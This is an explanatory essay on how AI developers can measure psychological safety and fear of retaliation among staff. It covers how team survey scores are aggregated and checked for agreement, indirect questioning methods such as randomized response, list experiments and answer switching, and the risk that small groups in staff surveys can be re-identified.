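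The expert panel that reviewed Boeing recommended that the company survey its safety culture regularly, and that leaders receive the results promptly and report on corrective action until it is complete. The panel did not consider this sufficient, and also told Boeing to have outside professionals assess its culture alongside its own staff. Similar advice would suit an AI developer whose only evidence is an annual human resources questionnaire.

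Guidance for prosecutors is less specific about methods. The US Department of Justice uses its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to judge whether a company under investigation made a serious effort to prevent misconduct. The September 2024 version includes questions about how the company measures its culture of compliance and what it did in response to the results. It also includes questions about how the company assesses employees' willingness to report misconduct, and whether it tests that they know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it. A company could use a survey to answer most of these questions.

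But the same guidance also includes questions about whether the company analyses the results of its investigations for patterns, and whether it tests the hotline by following a report from start to finish, which a survey cannot do. An AI developer could submit a realistic test report about a skipped safety evaluation, tell only the auditor and one board member that it was a test, and see whether the report reached anyone with the power to delay a release.

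## How are individual answers turned into a team score?

Combined data hid the details of individual refineries from BP's top managers. Survey reports can hide differences between members of a team of eight in the same way, because most give each team a single number, usually the mean of its members' answers. Edmondson defined psychological safety as a belief that team members share. If they don't share it, the mean may describe a belief that nobody on the team holds. An analyst who reports a team mean should either show that the members agree or explain what else the mean represents.

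Suppose two teams rate the statement "It is safe to report a safety problem here" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Eight 4s | Six 5s and two 1s |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.85 |
| Agreement index (rwg) | 1.00 | −0.71, reset to 0 |
| Share answering 1 | 0% | 25% |

A report that gave only the means would show two identical teams, although nobody in Team B answered 4.

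### What a team mean can stand for

*Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels* (Chan, 1998) classifies the ways researchers build a group score from individual scores. In an additive model, the group score is the sum or average of its members' scores, however much they differ. The average is justified by its usefulness, for example in predicting how well groups perform. In a consensus model, the group has a score only if its members agree, so the analyst must check agreement before averaging. In a dispersion model, the group score is the spread of its members' answers.

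Edmondson's definition requires a consensus model. By that standard, Team B has no level of psychological safety to report, and a mean of 4 is a mistake rather than a rough summary. Willingness to raise concerns, however, belongs to individuals. If 300 of 400 employees say they would report a failed test, 75% is a good description of those 400 people, whether or not they agree. Researchers can also treat psychological safety scores as personal views, if they say so. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction*, a 2026 study of operating-room nurses, treated each nurse's score as her own perception of the team.

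The wording of the question matters too. Chan distinguishes statements about oneself from statements about the group. All eight members of Team B could be right if the statement is "I feel safe reporting a problem". But if it is "People on this team feel safe reporting a problem", the six who answered 5 are wrong about at least two of their colleagues.

Chan distinguishes low agreement from high disagreement. A team whose answers are scattered from 1 to 5 has low agreement, because its members have no common view. Team B has high disagreement, because it has two camps, each in perfect agreement internally. Chan therefore advises against using the spread as a team score when the answers form separate clusters, and suggests plotting the answers to look for the subgroups behind the clusters.

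### Measuring agreement within a team

The standard deviation shows roughly how far answers lie from the team's mean. In Team B, six answers are 1 point from the mean and two are 3 points away, so the squared distances add up to 6 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 24. Dividing 24 by 7, one less than the number of members, gives a variance of 3.43. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 1.85.

The most common index of agreement, rwg, compares this variance with what random answering would produce:

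rwg = 1 − (variance of the team's answers / variance of random answers)

If people answering at random choose each of A options equally often, the variance of their answers is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Team A scores 1 − 0/2 = 1, which means perfect agreement. Team B scores 1 − 3.43/2 = −0.71.

By convention, analysts treat negative values as sampling error and reset them to 0. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, warns that this discards information, because a negative value can be a sign of opposing camps. A score of 0 suggests that Team B's members answered at random, when they were more divided than that. O'Neill also describes an alternative index that compares a team's variance with the largest variance possible for its mean. It runs from 1 to −1, and Team B scores −1 because no team of eight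 with a mean of 4 could be more divided.

Researchers usually accept a team mean if rwg is at least 0.70. O'Neill traces this cut-off to little more than a phone call, and thinks it makes no sense to apply one number to every version of the index. The version for scales with several statements is particularly generous. If r is the single-statement value, calculated from the average variance of the statements, the value for a scale with J statements is:

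rwg(J) = J × r / (J × r + 1 − r)

If a team's average variance on Edmondson's seven statements is 1.5, then r = 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. Under one common guide, anything up to 0.30 counts as a lack of agreement. But the whole-scale formula gives 1.75/2.5 = 0.70, so the team passes.

The index also depends on how the analyst assumes random answers would be distributed. Ginsburg and Gilin Oore (2015), in *Patient safety climate strength*, analysed surveys from 442 staff in 24 Canadian emergency departments. On the questions about whether an error would have repercussions for someone's job, the median department scored 0.74 if random answers were assumed to be evenly spread, but 0.47 if they were assumed to be slightly skewed.

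Averaging the index across teams can again hide the teams whose members disagree. In *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, a 2026 study of safety at work, the mean rwg for team safety climate was 0.716, just above the cut-off, but 38.8% of the teams fell below the cut-off and the lowest scored 0.19. The study repeated its main analysis using only teams that passed on all its measures. That is a sensible check on the study's conclusions, but an auditor would want to know about the excluded teams.

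### Do teams differ from one another?

Two further statistics, both called intraclass correlations, describe a whole set of teams rather than one. ICC(1) is the share of the variance in individual answers that lies between teams. ICC(2) is the reliability of the team means, or how far differences between them reflect real differences rather than chance. With teams of equal size:

ICC(1) = B / (B + W)

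ICC(2) = B / (B + W/k)

W is the average variance within teams, k is the number of respondents per team, and B is the variance between teams beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a company has many teams of eight, W is 1.0, and the variance of the team means is 0.5. Chance alone would give the means a variance of W/k = 1.0/8 = 0.125, so B is 0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375. ICC(1) is then 0.375/1.375 = 0.27, and ICC(2) is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

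| Statistic | What it describes | Customary cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Spread of answers within one team | None |
| rwg | Agreement within one team | 0.70 |
| ICC(1) | Share of variance between teams | 0.05 |
| ICC(2) | Reliability of team means | 0.70, sometimes 0.60 |

ICC(2) depends heavily on group size. Tawfik, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU*, surveyed 2,073 staff in 44 neonatal intensive care units, about 47 per unit. ICC(1) was only 0.06, but ICC(2) was a respectable 0.75. With eight respondents per unit, the same ICC(1) would give an ICC(2) of about 0.34. In *A question of time*, a 2022 study of psychological safety in teams, ICC(1) was much higher, between 0.14 and 0.26, but ICC(2) was only 0.37 to 0.58, which is consistent with about four respondents per team. An AI developer with small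 teams should therefore be very cautious about ranking them by mean score.

Researchers often average individual answers into a team score even when a statistic misses its cut-off. *The ripple effect of strain in times of change* (2024) reports an ICC(2) of 0.036 for psychological safety, cites a cut-off of 0.60, calls it arbitrary and averages the scores. The figure may be a misprint for 0.36, since the study also found significant differences between teams, but 0.36 would still miss the cut-off. *Joint problem-solving orientation, mutual value recognition, and performance in fluid teamwork environments*, a 2024 hospital study, gives the typical range for ICC(1) as 0.01 to 0.45, which would include almost any result. When a survey firm tells an auditor that its data "met the criteria for aggregation", the auditor should ask which criteria it used and what the values were.

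In the Canadian emergency departments, ICC(1) for job repercussions, the subject closest to retaliation, was 0.02. Staff views on it varied a great deal, but almost none of that variation was between departments. Ranking the departments would therefore have been nearly worthless, and it would have been more useful to ask which people within them expected repercussions.

### Why the two low scorers matter most

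A team mean can work reasonably well if each member is equally likely to notice a danger. Suppose people who answer 5 have a 90% chance of reporting a danger they notice, those who answer 4 have a 70% chance, and those who answer 1 have a 10% chance. If a random member of Team A notices a danger, the chance of a report is 70%. In Team B, it is 6/8 × 90% + 2/8 × 10%, also 70%.

But some team members are more likely than others to notice a danger. If the two low scorers in Team B run its safety tests, they will probably be the first to see a bad result, and the chance of a report drops to 10% because the six who feel safe haven't seen it.

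The low scores may also come from experience. Perhaps the two raised a problem last year and their manager stopped inviting them to meetings, while the other six have never had a reason to raise one and are assuming it would be safe. The two could also be angry about their pay. An auditor can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but would learn more by finding out why people like these answered 1 than by interviewing more people who answered 5.

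### Do divided teams do worse?

Researchers call agreement about a group's climate "climate strength". The evidence that it matters beyond the mean score is fairly good but not entirely consistent.

Loignon and Wormington (2022), in *Psychologically Safe for Some, but Not All*, studied 278 senior leadership teams, with about seven members each, for the Center for Creative Leadership, which trains executives. They used Edmondson's scale and sorted the teams by the pattern of their answers. Only 38% of teams had a shared view. In about 32%, a minority felt less safe than everyone else, and in about 31%, a minority felt safer. Average within-team agreement (rwg) was 0.85, high enough that an analyst using the usual cut-offs would have treated these differences as random error.

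With the mean held constant, teams with a shared view had the highest performance and the least conflict. Teams in which a minority felt slightly less safe had more personal conflict, by about half a standard deviation. But members rated their own division's performance. The survey also took place at one time, so conflict may have caused the split in views. Seven answers are very few for identifying a pattern, and the most extreme pattern appeared in just five teams. Oddly, teams with a shared view also reported the least respect for their leaders.

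In the neonatal study, Tawfik and colleagues looked at how long very small babies stayed in hospital, an outcome that staff did not rate. The percentage of staff with positive scores did not by itself predict length of stay, but stays were about four days shorter in units where staff agreed more. The shortest stays were in units where staff agreed and few of them gave positive scores. Perhaps staff who agree that safety is poor work together to improve it. The result could also be due to chance, since agreement and positive scores usually went together (correlation 0.61) and few of the 44 units can have combined strong agreement with low scores.

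Agreement is not a goal in itself. If all eight members of a team answer 1, the lowest score, the agreement index rwg is a perfect 1.00. Dawson, González-Romá and colleagues, who studied 56 UK hospitals, say the literature is unclear on how far climate strength, the degree to which members agree about their climate, is a good thing. A developer that rewarded managers for agreement could encourage them to remove people who disagree.

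### Who gives the low scores?

An auditor can check whether low scorers have something in common, but there is little research on this. Loignon and Wormington did not test what set their minorities apart. They cite earlier work in which members of the same team differed in their views of psychological safety when the team had been together for less than a year and a half, and other work in which members' views were closer when the leader had similar relationships with everyone. At a developer that hires quickly and often reorganises, some splits may simply reflect new teams.

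Rank is a likely factor in the split, since NHS managers tend to answer some questions more favourably than other staff. The leadership study included each team's leader, so in some teams the one person who felt much safer than the rest may have been the leader. The split may also come from a bad relationship between two members. *Team Psychological Safety (De)Composition* (2025) models a team's psychological safety as starting with how pairs of members see each other, so one bad relationship could produce a low score in an otherwise happy team.

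There is less evidence on whether low scorers have raised concerns before. Ginsburg and Gilin Oore had no data on their respondents' characteristics. Miceli and Near found that external whistleblowers saw the greatest risk of retaliation, which suggests that having raised concerns could matter a lot. A developer can find out by asking respondents whether they have raised a safety concern in the past 12 months and comparing the answers of those who have with everyone else's.

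### Rules for reporting the results

Ginsburg and Gilin Oore recommend reporting three things for each unit: the level of the scores, their standard deviation, and a chart of how many people gave each score. For an audit of safety reporting, the following rules would be more useful:

1. For each question, show how many people chose each answer.
2. Give the number and percentage who chose the lowest answer.
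3. Break these results down by seniority, by function and by whether people have raised a concern.
4. Never give a company-wide mean on its own.

The full distribution is necessary because every summary loses information. Two of the Canadian emergency departments had means of about 3 on job repercussions and similar shares of positive scores (22% and 25%). But rwg was 0.17 in the first, where staff used the whole scale, and 0.86 in the second, where staff clustered around the middle. The standard deviation would separate these two departments, but it doesn't show whether most answers were high or low. Team B's would still be 1.85 if six members had answered 1 and two had answered 5.

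Mascherek and Schwappach (2017), in *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, show why the lowest scores should be reported separately. They surveyed staff at two Swiss hospital organisations twice, 15 months apart, and counted everyone whose average was 2 or below on a five-point scale. At one site the mean was 4.0 both times, but the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and the share of low scorers from 0% to 7.7%. Agreement (rwg) barely moved, from 0.84 to 0.82, so the mean and rwg alone would not have revealed the increase in low scorers.

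They treated more than 10% low scorers as a warning, and this site was below that threshold. A fixed percentage is a crude test, because 7.7% could be one person in 13, while 10% of a department of 400 is 40 people. The second rule therefore requires the number as well as the percentage.

A company-wide mean can hide a group in which many people chose the lowest answer. Suppose 400 employees respond, 20 of them (5%) choose the lowest answer, scored 1, and the other 380 average 4.2. The company's mean is 4.04, which looks healthy. If eight of those 20 employees belong to a 20-person group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, a breakdown by function would show that 40% of the group chose the lowest answer.

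Now suppose the 20 low scorers are spread evenly over five departments of 80. Each department has four, or 5%, so no department stands out. Suppose also that 40 of the 400 employees have raised a concern, and that 14 of the 20 low scorers are among them. Then 35% of those who raised a concern chose the lowest answer, compared with 1.7% of everyone else. The auditor would find this only by using the question about raising concerns. It would not prove retaliation, because the problems these employees saw may have lowered their opinion of the company, but the auditor would know which cases to examine.

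These rules conflict with anonymity in small groups. Both the Canadian and Swiss studies left out groups with fewer than ten respondents, which would exclude Team B. Merging it with Team A gives a group of 16 with a mean of 4.0 and two people, or 12.5%, at the bottom. The warning sign is still visible in the distribution, but not in the mean. It would be much harder to notice if the company merged Team B with ten teams like Team A, because only two of 88 people would have low scores.

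### Could the split be an accident?

Team B's manager could reasonably object that two answers prove nothing. Someone may have had an argument that morning, or read "safe" as "unsafe". In a small team, one such answer has a large effect. If one member of Team A had ticked 1 by mistake, rwg would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.44. In a group of 80 who otherwise all answered 4, the same mistake would have lowered rwg only to 0.94.

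Accidents like this would also be common. If 5% of staff independently give the lowest answer because of a bad day or a misreading, a team of eight has about a 34% chance of at least one such answer and about a 6% chance of at least two. A company with 50 teams of that size would therefore have about three with two or more low scorers, even if nobody was afraid.

An auditor should not report a problem in Team B based on one question. The raw responses may show whether people answered it by mistake. If the same two people also answered that the company would ignore a report and that they would not use the hotline, a misreading is unlikely. A bad day could still explain all three answers, but it probably wouldn't explain a similar split in the same team a year later. The company can also estimate how many people answer carelessly by including a statement such as "Please tick 'agree' here" and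 counting those who don't.

The auditor can also count the divided teams across the company before looking into any one of them. If three of the 50 teams have two or more people at the bottom, accidents are enough to explain it. If 12 teams do, accidents could explain it only if about 12% of all staff had misread the question or had a bad day.

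## Will frightened staff answer truthfully, and can indirect questions help?

Accidents can produce low scores in a healthy team. Fear can also make an unhealthy team score high, because an employee who expects punishment for reporting a danger may expect it for a frank survey answer too. If two of the eight people in Team A ticked 4 only because it looked safe, the team would still have a mean of 4.0 and perfect agreement. No analysis of those scores could reveal the problem, so researchers have tried asking the question differently.

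### Wanting approval and fearing exposure

Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people give the answer they think is approved of or safe. Wanting approval and wanting safety are different motives. An engineer may say she would report a failed test because that is what good engineers do, and she would give the same answer even if nobody could read it. Her colleague may give that answer because he thinks the director will see it. A stronger guarantee of anonymity could change his answer but probably not hers.

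In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that sensitivity bias depends on four conditions. Respondents have someone in mind, such as an interviewer, an employer or themselves. They think this person could learn or guess their answer, that the person prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for them. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question may work well. An auditor could use a few interviews to find out who staff think reads their answers and what they expect to happen if those answers are critical.

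The bias can also run in opposite directions within one company. On a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, colleagues may admire distrust of management, so some members exaggerate their doubts. On a product team, people may hide theirs. If ten people exaggerate their doubts and ten others hide them, the errors cancel out in the company's overall figure but distort the figures for both teams.

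### Does anonymity make people more honest?

In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect an answer to a person. In a confidential survey, someone, often an outside firm, can make that connection but promises not to tell the employer. In an identified survey, the employer sees who gave each answer. Few experiments appear to compare all three among the staff of one company.

The closest evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), a study of a Bangladeshi garment maker. Interviewers phoned workers to ask about harassment by their supervisors, and for a random group they left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. In that group, reports of threats were 1.0 percentage point higher, physical harassment 2.8 points and sexual harassment 0.5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the margins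 of error were around four points, so a moderate effect is possible. The interviewers had got both groups' phone numbers from the company's human resources department, so the study compared two levels of confidentiality, neither of them anonymous.

Evidence from outside the workplace suggests that anonymity reduces false answers but still leaves many. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study that asked university alumni about poor grades and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common when a human interviewer phoned, but remained common in online and automated phone surveys.

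Anonymity may also make some people less truthful, because it removes the risk that a lie will come to light. In Höglinger and Jann's own experiment, about 6,500 online workers could win $2 in a dice game, and a survey later asked whether they had played honestly. In one version they predicted a roll in their heads, so nobody could catch a cheat. About 25% cheated, and only 10% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. In the other version the software could record the roll. Only about 5% cheated, but about 70% of them admitted it. People who cheat when someone could catch them are probably unusual, so this is not a clean comparison.

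### What an honest answer could cost at an AI developer

Staff at AI developers often receive part of their pay as shares that vest only after they have stayed for a set time, and they usually lose any unvested shares if they leave. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that someone will trace a critical answer to him and dismiss him. His expected loss is $5,000, and he gains almost nothing by answering truthfully. For a colleague with $20,000 in unvested shares and the same chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $100, so the same promise of confidentiality might satisfy her but not him.

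The job market for this work is also small, so a researcher with a reputation as a troublemaker might worry that most possible employers would not hire them. Movchan Agency's survey of AI workers found fears of blacklisting and of losing equity, although it is unclear who responded.

Nobody appears to have measured whether these fears change survey answers at AI developers. The fears might have less effect than you would expect from the sums involved, since people with rare skills and large savings can often afford to lose a job.

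### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to hide each person's answer behind chance. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a version with a spinner. For a survey about retaliation, it would work like this:

1. The employee sees two opposite statements. Statement A is "I would keep quiet about a safety problem for fear of retaliation." Statement B is "I would not keep quiet about a safety problem for fear of retaliation."
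2. The employee spins a spinner in private. It selects A with a known probability p, such as 0.7, and B the rest of the time.
3. The employee answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement the spinner selected.

Nobody else can tell what a "true" means for one person, but the analyst can still estimate the share of the whole group who would keep quiet. If that share is π, the expected share of "true" answers, λ, is:

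λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Rearranging this gives the estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 152 of 400 employees answer "true", λ is 0.38 and the estimate is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%.

With n respondents, the variance of the estimate is:

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The first term on the right, 0.0004, is the variance of a truthful direct question, and the second, 0.0033, is the extra variance from the spinner. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for a truthful direct question. Almost all of the error comes from the spinner, so it would remain even if every employee answered.

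The probability p determines how much protection people get. In this example 20% of staff would keep quiet, and among those who answered "true" the share is 0.14/0.38, or 37%. A manager who saw a "true" would have learned something, but the employee would still more likely than not be someone who would speak up. A more protective spinner gives a less precise estimate:

| Probability of statement A | Chance that a "true" comes from someone who would keep quiet | Standard error with 400 respondents |
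|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 12 points |
| 0.7 | 37% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 69% | 3 points |
| 1.0 (a direct question) | 100% | 2 points |

Repeating the question weakens the protection. If a company can link four quarterly surveys, and someone spins again each time and answers "true" in all four, the company's estimate of the chance that this person would keep quiet rises to 88%. A leak of the raw responses from a single survey would reveal little, but it would reveal much more if the analyst added noise only to the published results.

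### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. The analyst randomly splits the staff into two groups. The control group sees a list of harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. For fear of retaliation, the treatment group's list might be:

- I prefer to start work before eight in the morning.
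- I do my best work late at night.
- I would like to have more meetings.
- I sometimes eat lunch at my desk.
- I would keep quiet about a safety problem for fear of retaliation.

The control group sees only the first four statements. If its average count is 1.8 and the treatment group's is 2.0, the difference of 0.2 means an estimated 20% would keep quiet. This assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement does not change how they answer the others.

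The count doesn't hide an employee's answer at either end of the scale. Someone in the treatment group who answers "5" has admitted to the fear, so an employee for whom all five statements are true may answer "4" instead. This is called a ceiling effect. Someone who answers "0" has denied the fear, which is a floor effect. This does no harm here but would matter if "no" were the sensitive answer. The list above reduces both problems. Few people prefer both early mornings and late nights, so few will reach five, and most people sometimes eat at their desks, so few will answer zero. The company also can't look up these preferences or habits and subtract them from the count, as it could with someone's start date.

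Precision is poor because only half the staff see the sensitive statement, and variation in answers to the other statements adds noise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in both, the standard error is the square root of (1/200 + 1/200), or 10 percentage points. In a double list experiment, everyone gets two different lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. According to Blair and colleagues, this roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

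### How many respondents does each method need?

Suppose again that 20% of staff would keep quiet. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Respondents | Truthful direct question | Warner's design (p = 0.7) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 43 | 71 |
| 50 | 6 | 17 | 28 |
| 400 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Neither indirect method is useful for a team of eight or a department of 50. With 400 respondents, Warner's design would give a range of about 8% to 32%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a serious problem from a rare one across the company. The list experiment's range would be about 0% to 40%, so it is better suited to companies with around 2,000 respondents or more.

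Changes over time are harder to detect. With 400 respondents each year, the estimate would have to move by about 17 percentage points with Warner's design, or about 28 with a list experiment, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

These figures assume that people answer the direct question truthfully. If they don't, an indirect method may come closer to the truth despite its larger random error. With 400 respondents, Warner's design does better on average if the bias in the direct question is more than about 6 points, and the list experiment does better if it is more than about 10. The threshold is lower for larger surveys. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the original paper, gives a threshold of 5.6 points for a list experiment with 1,000 people.

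Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases where researchers had expected bias. The bias was typically under 10 points. Where researchers expected people to hide something, the corrected average was 3.5 points. But people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14.2 points. That may be the closest parallel to staff answering questions about their employer, since in both cases a powerful body prefers one answer and can punish people for another. The review has no separate estimate for employees. It also measures bias by the gap between the two methods, so it would understate the bias if people were not fully honest in the list experiments either.

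### Tests against known answers

Comparing survey estimates of an embarrassing behaviour with the truth is a better test of accuracy than assuming, as researchers often do, that higher estimates are more accurate. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) made this comparison for a 2011 Mississippi referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. The survey covered people who had voted in 19 counties where 65% of votes were "no". When asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", and about a fifth didn't answer.

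After weighting, the direct question underestimated the "no" vote by an average of 24 points per county, and the list experiment underestimated it by 15. Randomized response was within about 4 points. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where they expected a large bias, so the direct question would probably do better elsewhere.

The success of randomized response is also hard to explain. Respondents tossed a coin and were supposed to say "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes". Anyone who said "no" had therefore revealed a "no" vote, which people were reluctant to admit. Perhaps they didn't notice, or the odd procedure made them take the question more seriously. Some probably didn't follow the instructions, because 65% of those who revealed the result of a practice toss reported heads. For a question about fear of retaliation, the coin would have to force the answer that admits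 fear, so that giving this answer wouldn't prove that someone was afraid.

Results were less encouraging in Höglinger and Jann's dice games, where neither of two common forms of randomized response got significantly more cheats to confess than a direct question did. A newer form, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, and people report only whether their two answers match. In the version of the game where nobody could catch a cheat, almost 30% of cheats confessed this way, compared with 10% when asked directly.

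However, the crosswise model also produced false confessions from about 11% of honest players in that game and 12% in the other. At a company with 400 employees, none of whom feared retaliation, an 11% error would make it look as if 44 of them did. Random answering could explain the false confessions. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random counts, on average, as half a confession, so about a fifth of the honest players answering that way would be enough.

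Defenders of the crosswise model have replied to this concern. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a traffic offence. Telling students to make a good impression distorted their direct answers but not the crosswise estimates. The crosswise estimates would also be unaffected if many students answered at random, since random answers don't depend on instructions. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tested this explanation and argue that the method does more than collect random answers. An auditor should still ask what the false confession rate was among people like the company's staff.

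### Why people refuse to give the cover answer

Randomized response also depends on people with nothing to hide giving answers that could look like admissions. Across nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found that people worried others would read an innocent answer as an admission. Some of the technique's estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the researchers described it as desirable.

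A company could easily run into the same problem. Suppose 400 employees each toss a coin. Those who get heads must say "yes, I fear retaliation", and the others answer truthfully. If 20% are afraid and everyone complies, the expected result is 200 forced "yes" answers and 40 truthful ones. The share of "yes" answers is then 60%, and the estimate is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 20%. If 30 people who toss heads refuse to say "yes", the estimate drops to 5%. If 50 refuse, it drops to −5%. An auditor would know that a negative estimate is wrong, but could take 5% as evidence that few employees are afraid.

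People who refuse to give the forced "yes" also remove cover from those who need it. If nobody gives it, every "yes" comes from someone who is afraid, and those people will stop saying it. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that randomized response therefore works no better than a direct question when respondents think strategically. In laboratory experiments for the 2019 working paper, they found that participants moved towards this outcome when they could learn from other people's results. An annual survey gives staff a similar chance to learn. List experiments have a related weakness, because a manager could tell a team to keep its counts low.

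### An experiment that switched workers' answers

Chassang and Zehnder's alternative is "hard garbling", in which the survey system, not the respondent, adds the noise. The system always records a "yes" as "yes" but switches a random share of "no" answers to "yes". Nobody has to give a false answer, and the records will contain false complaints even if no one complains. In their laboratory experiments, this worked better than asking directly.

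Boudreau and colleagues tested an indirect method with a company that employed more than 25,000 people. According to *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the trial's registration, the survey took place at two factories between September and November 2021. It reached 2,245 workers, mostly women, by phone outside working hours. Interviewers asked whether the worker's supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. A random half answered directly. For the others, the system switched one in five "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand.

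The researchers estimated the share of workers who had really said "yes" by subtracting 0.2 from the recorded share of "yes" answers and dividing the result by 0.8. If 36% of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimate is 0.16/0.8, or 20%.

| Type of harassment | Reported under the standard direct survey | Increase with switching | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
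| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

All three increases were statistically significant at the 1% level. The percentages for physical and sexual harassment are so large because very few workers reported either when asked directly.

Boudreau and colleagues did not know who had been harassed, so they had to assume that nobody made a false complaint. The increases are nearly identical for three different questions, which is what a fixed rate of mistaken "yes" answers would produce. But some evidence suggests that mistaken answers don't explain the increases. About 9% of workers got at least one question about the procedure wrong, and when the researchers counted those workers as having said "no", the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points. The effect on reports of threats was also larger for men (12 points) than for women (3 points), whereas confusion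 should have affected both about equally.

A general feeling of reassurance probably doesn't explain the results either. Right after the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and workers in the switching group were no more likely to say "yes". Friendly conversation before the survey also had no clear effect on reports of harassment.

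The company's own reporting channels would have shown far fewer threats. The estimate with switching was that 13.5% of workers had been threatened. From workers' direct answers, the researchers calculated that about 3.7% had been threatened and had reported it internally.

The researchers could also estimate how victims were distributed across 112 teams without knowing which workers had complained. In 72% of teams, at least one worker had suffered threats, but only 17% of those teams had two or more. A company that investigates only when several people complain would therefore miss most cases. This matters to an AI developer deciding whether one low score in a team of eight deserves attention.

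### Could an AI developer do the same?

Switching answers is more precise than Warner's design. With 400 respondents and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 3 points. If the system picks exactly 80 of the 400 places in advance and records a "yes" in each, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, close to the 2 points of a truthful direct question. But switching protects respondents less, because a recorded "yes" has a 56% chance of being real, compared with 37% for Warner's design, and a recorded "no" is always real.

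Staff also have to trust the system. In the garment study, the interviewer heard the real answer. The researchers also discarded 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the data entry procedure. Engineers at an AI developer would probably ask who can see which answers the system switched, since anyone with that record could recover the originals. The study's results may not apply to these engineers, because the factory workers averaged under seven years of schooling. Engineers may understand the procedure more easily, but they may also be more suspicious of it.

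Indirect questions may be most useful for checking whether direct answers are too reassuring. Suppose a developer splits 400 employees at random into two halves and asks everyone whether they would keep quiet about a safety problem for fear of retaliation. In the half that answers directly, 20 of 200 (10%) say "yes". In the other half, the survey system picks 40 people at random in advance and records "yes" for them whatever they answer. If it records 80 "yes" answers in total, the remaining 40 come from 160 people, which gives an estimate of 25%. The gap between the halves is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

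To check for mistaken answers, the company could also ask both halves about something true of nobody, such as attending a training course that never took place. If the estimate for that question is close to zero, the 15-point gap is good evidence that staff are hiding their fear in the direct survey. If there is no gap, staff may be answering the direct question honestly or may not trust the switching.

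## How small can a group be before answers identify people?

Most staff surveys ask for direct answers without using chance to disguise them. Respondents' privacy then depends on limiting who can link answers to names and which results managers see. Both limits can fail, and limiting which results are shown can also hide small teams' results from an auditor.

### Links, staff records and background questions

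OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026), from the US government's human resources agency, compares anonymous surveys with confidential ones, where someone could still connect answers to names. An anonymous survey may make people more candid, but someone can answer twice, and the organisation can't send reminders only to people who haven't answered. Sending each employee a personal link, tied to a record of who has taken part, solves both problems, but that record could also connect each answer to a name. An employee who gets a reminder meant only for people who haven't answered can tell that someone is tracking who has.

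Organisations also want to know where each respondent works. OPM warns that a survey cannot be anonymous if the software takes this information from personnel files, because the software has to identify each respondent. OPM still recommends this method where feasible, since people make mistakes when they pick their own unit from a list.

Asking respondents for their details avoids linking answers to personnel files, but a few details can be enough for re-identification, which means working out who gave an answer meant to be anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that zip code, birth date and gender together are unique for 87% of Americans. Suppose a developer asks 400 respondents for their department (8 options), seniority (4), office (3), length of service (4) and gender (2). There are 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 768 possible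 combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about 59% of respondents would have one that no other respondent shared. Real staff cluster in certain jobs and offices, so the share would probably be lower, but anyone with a staff list could still identify many of them. The UK's Cabinet Office recognises this risk in its survey of civil servants, collecting the answers in an anonymised format but treating them as identifiable data.

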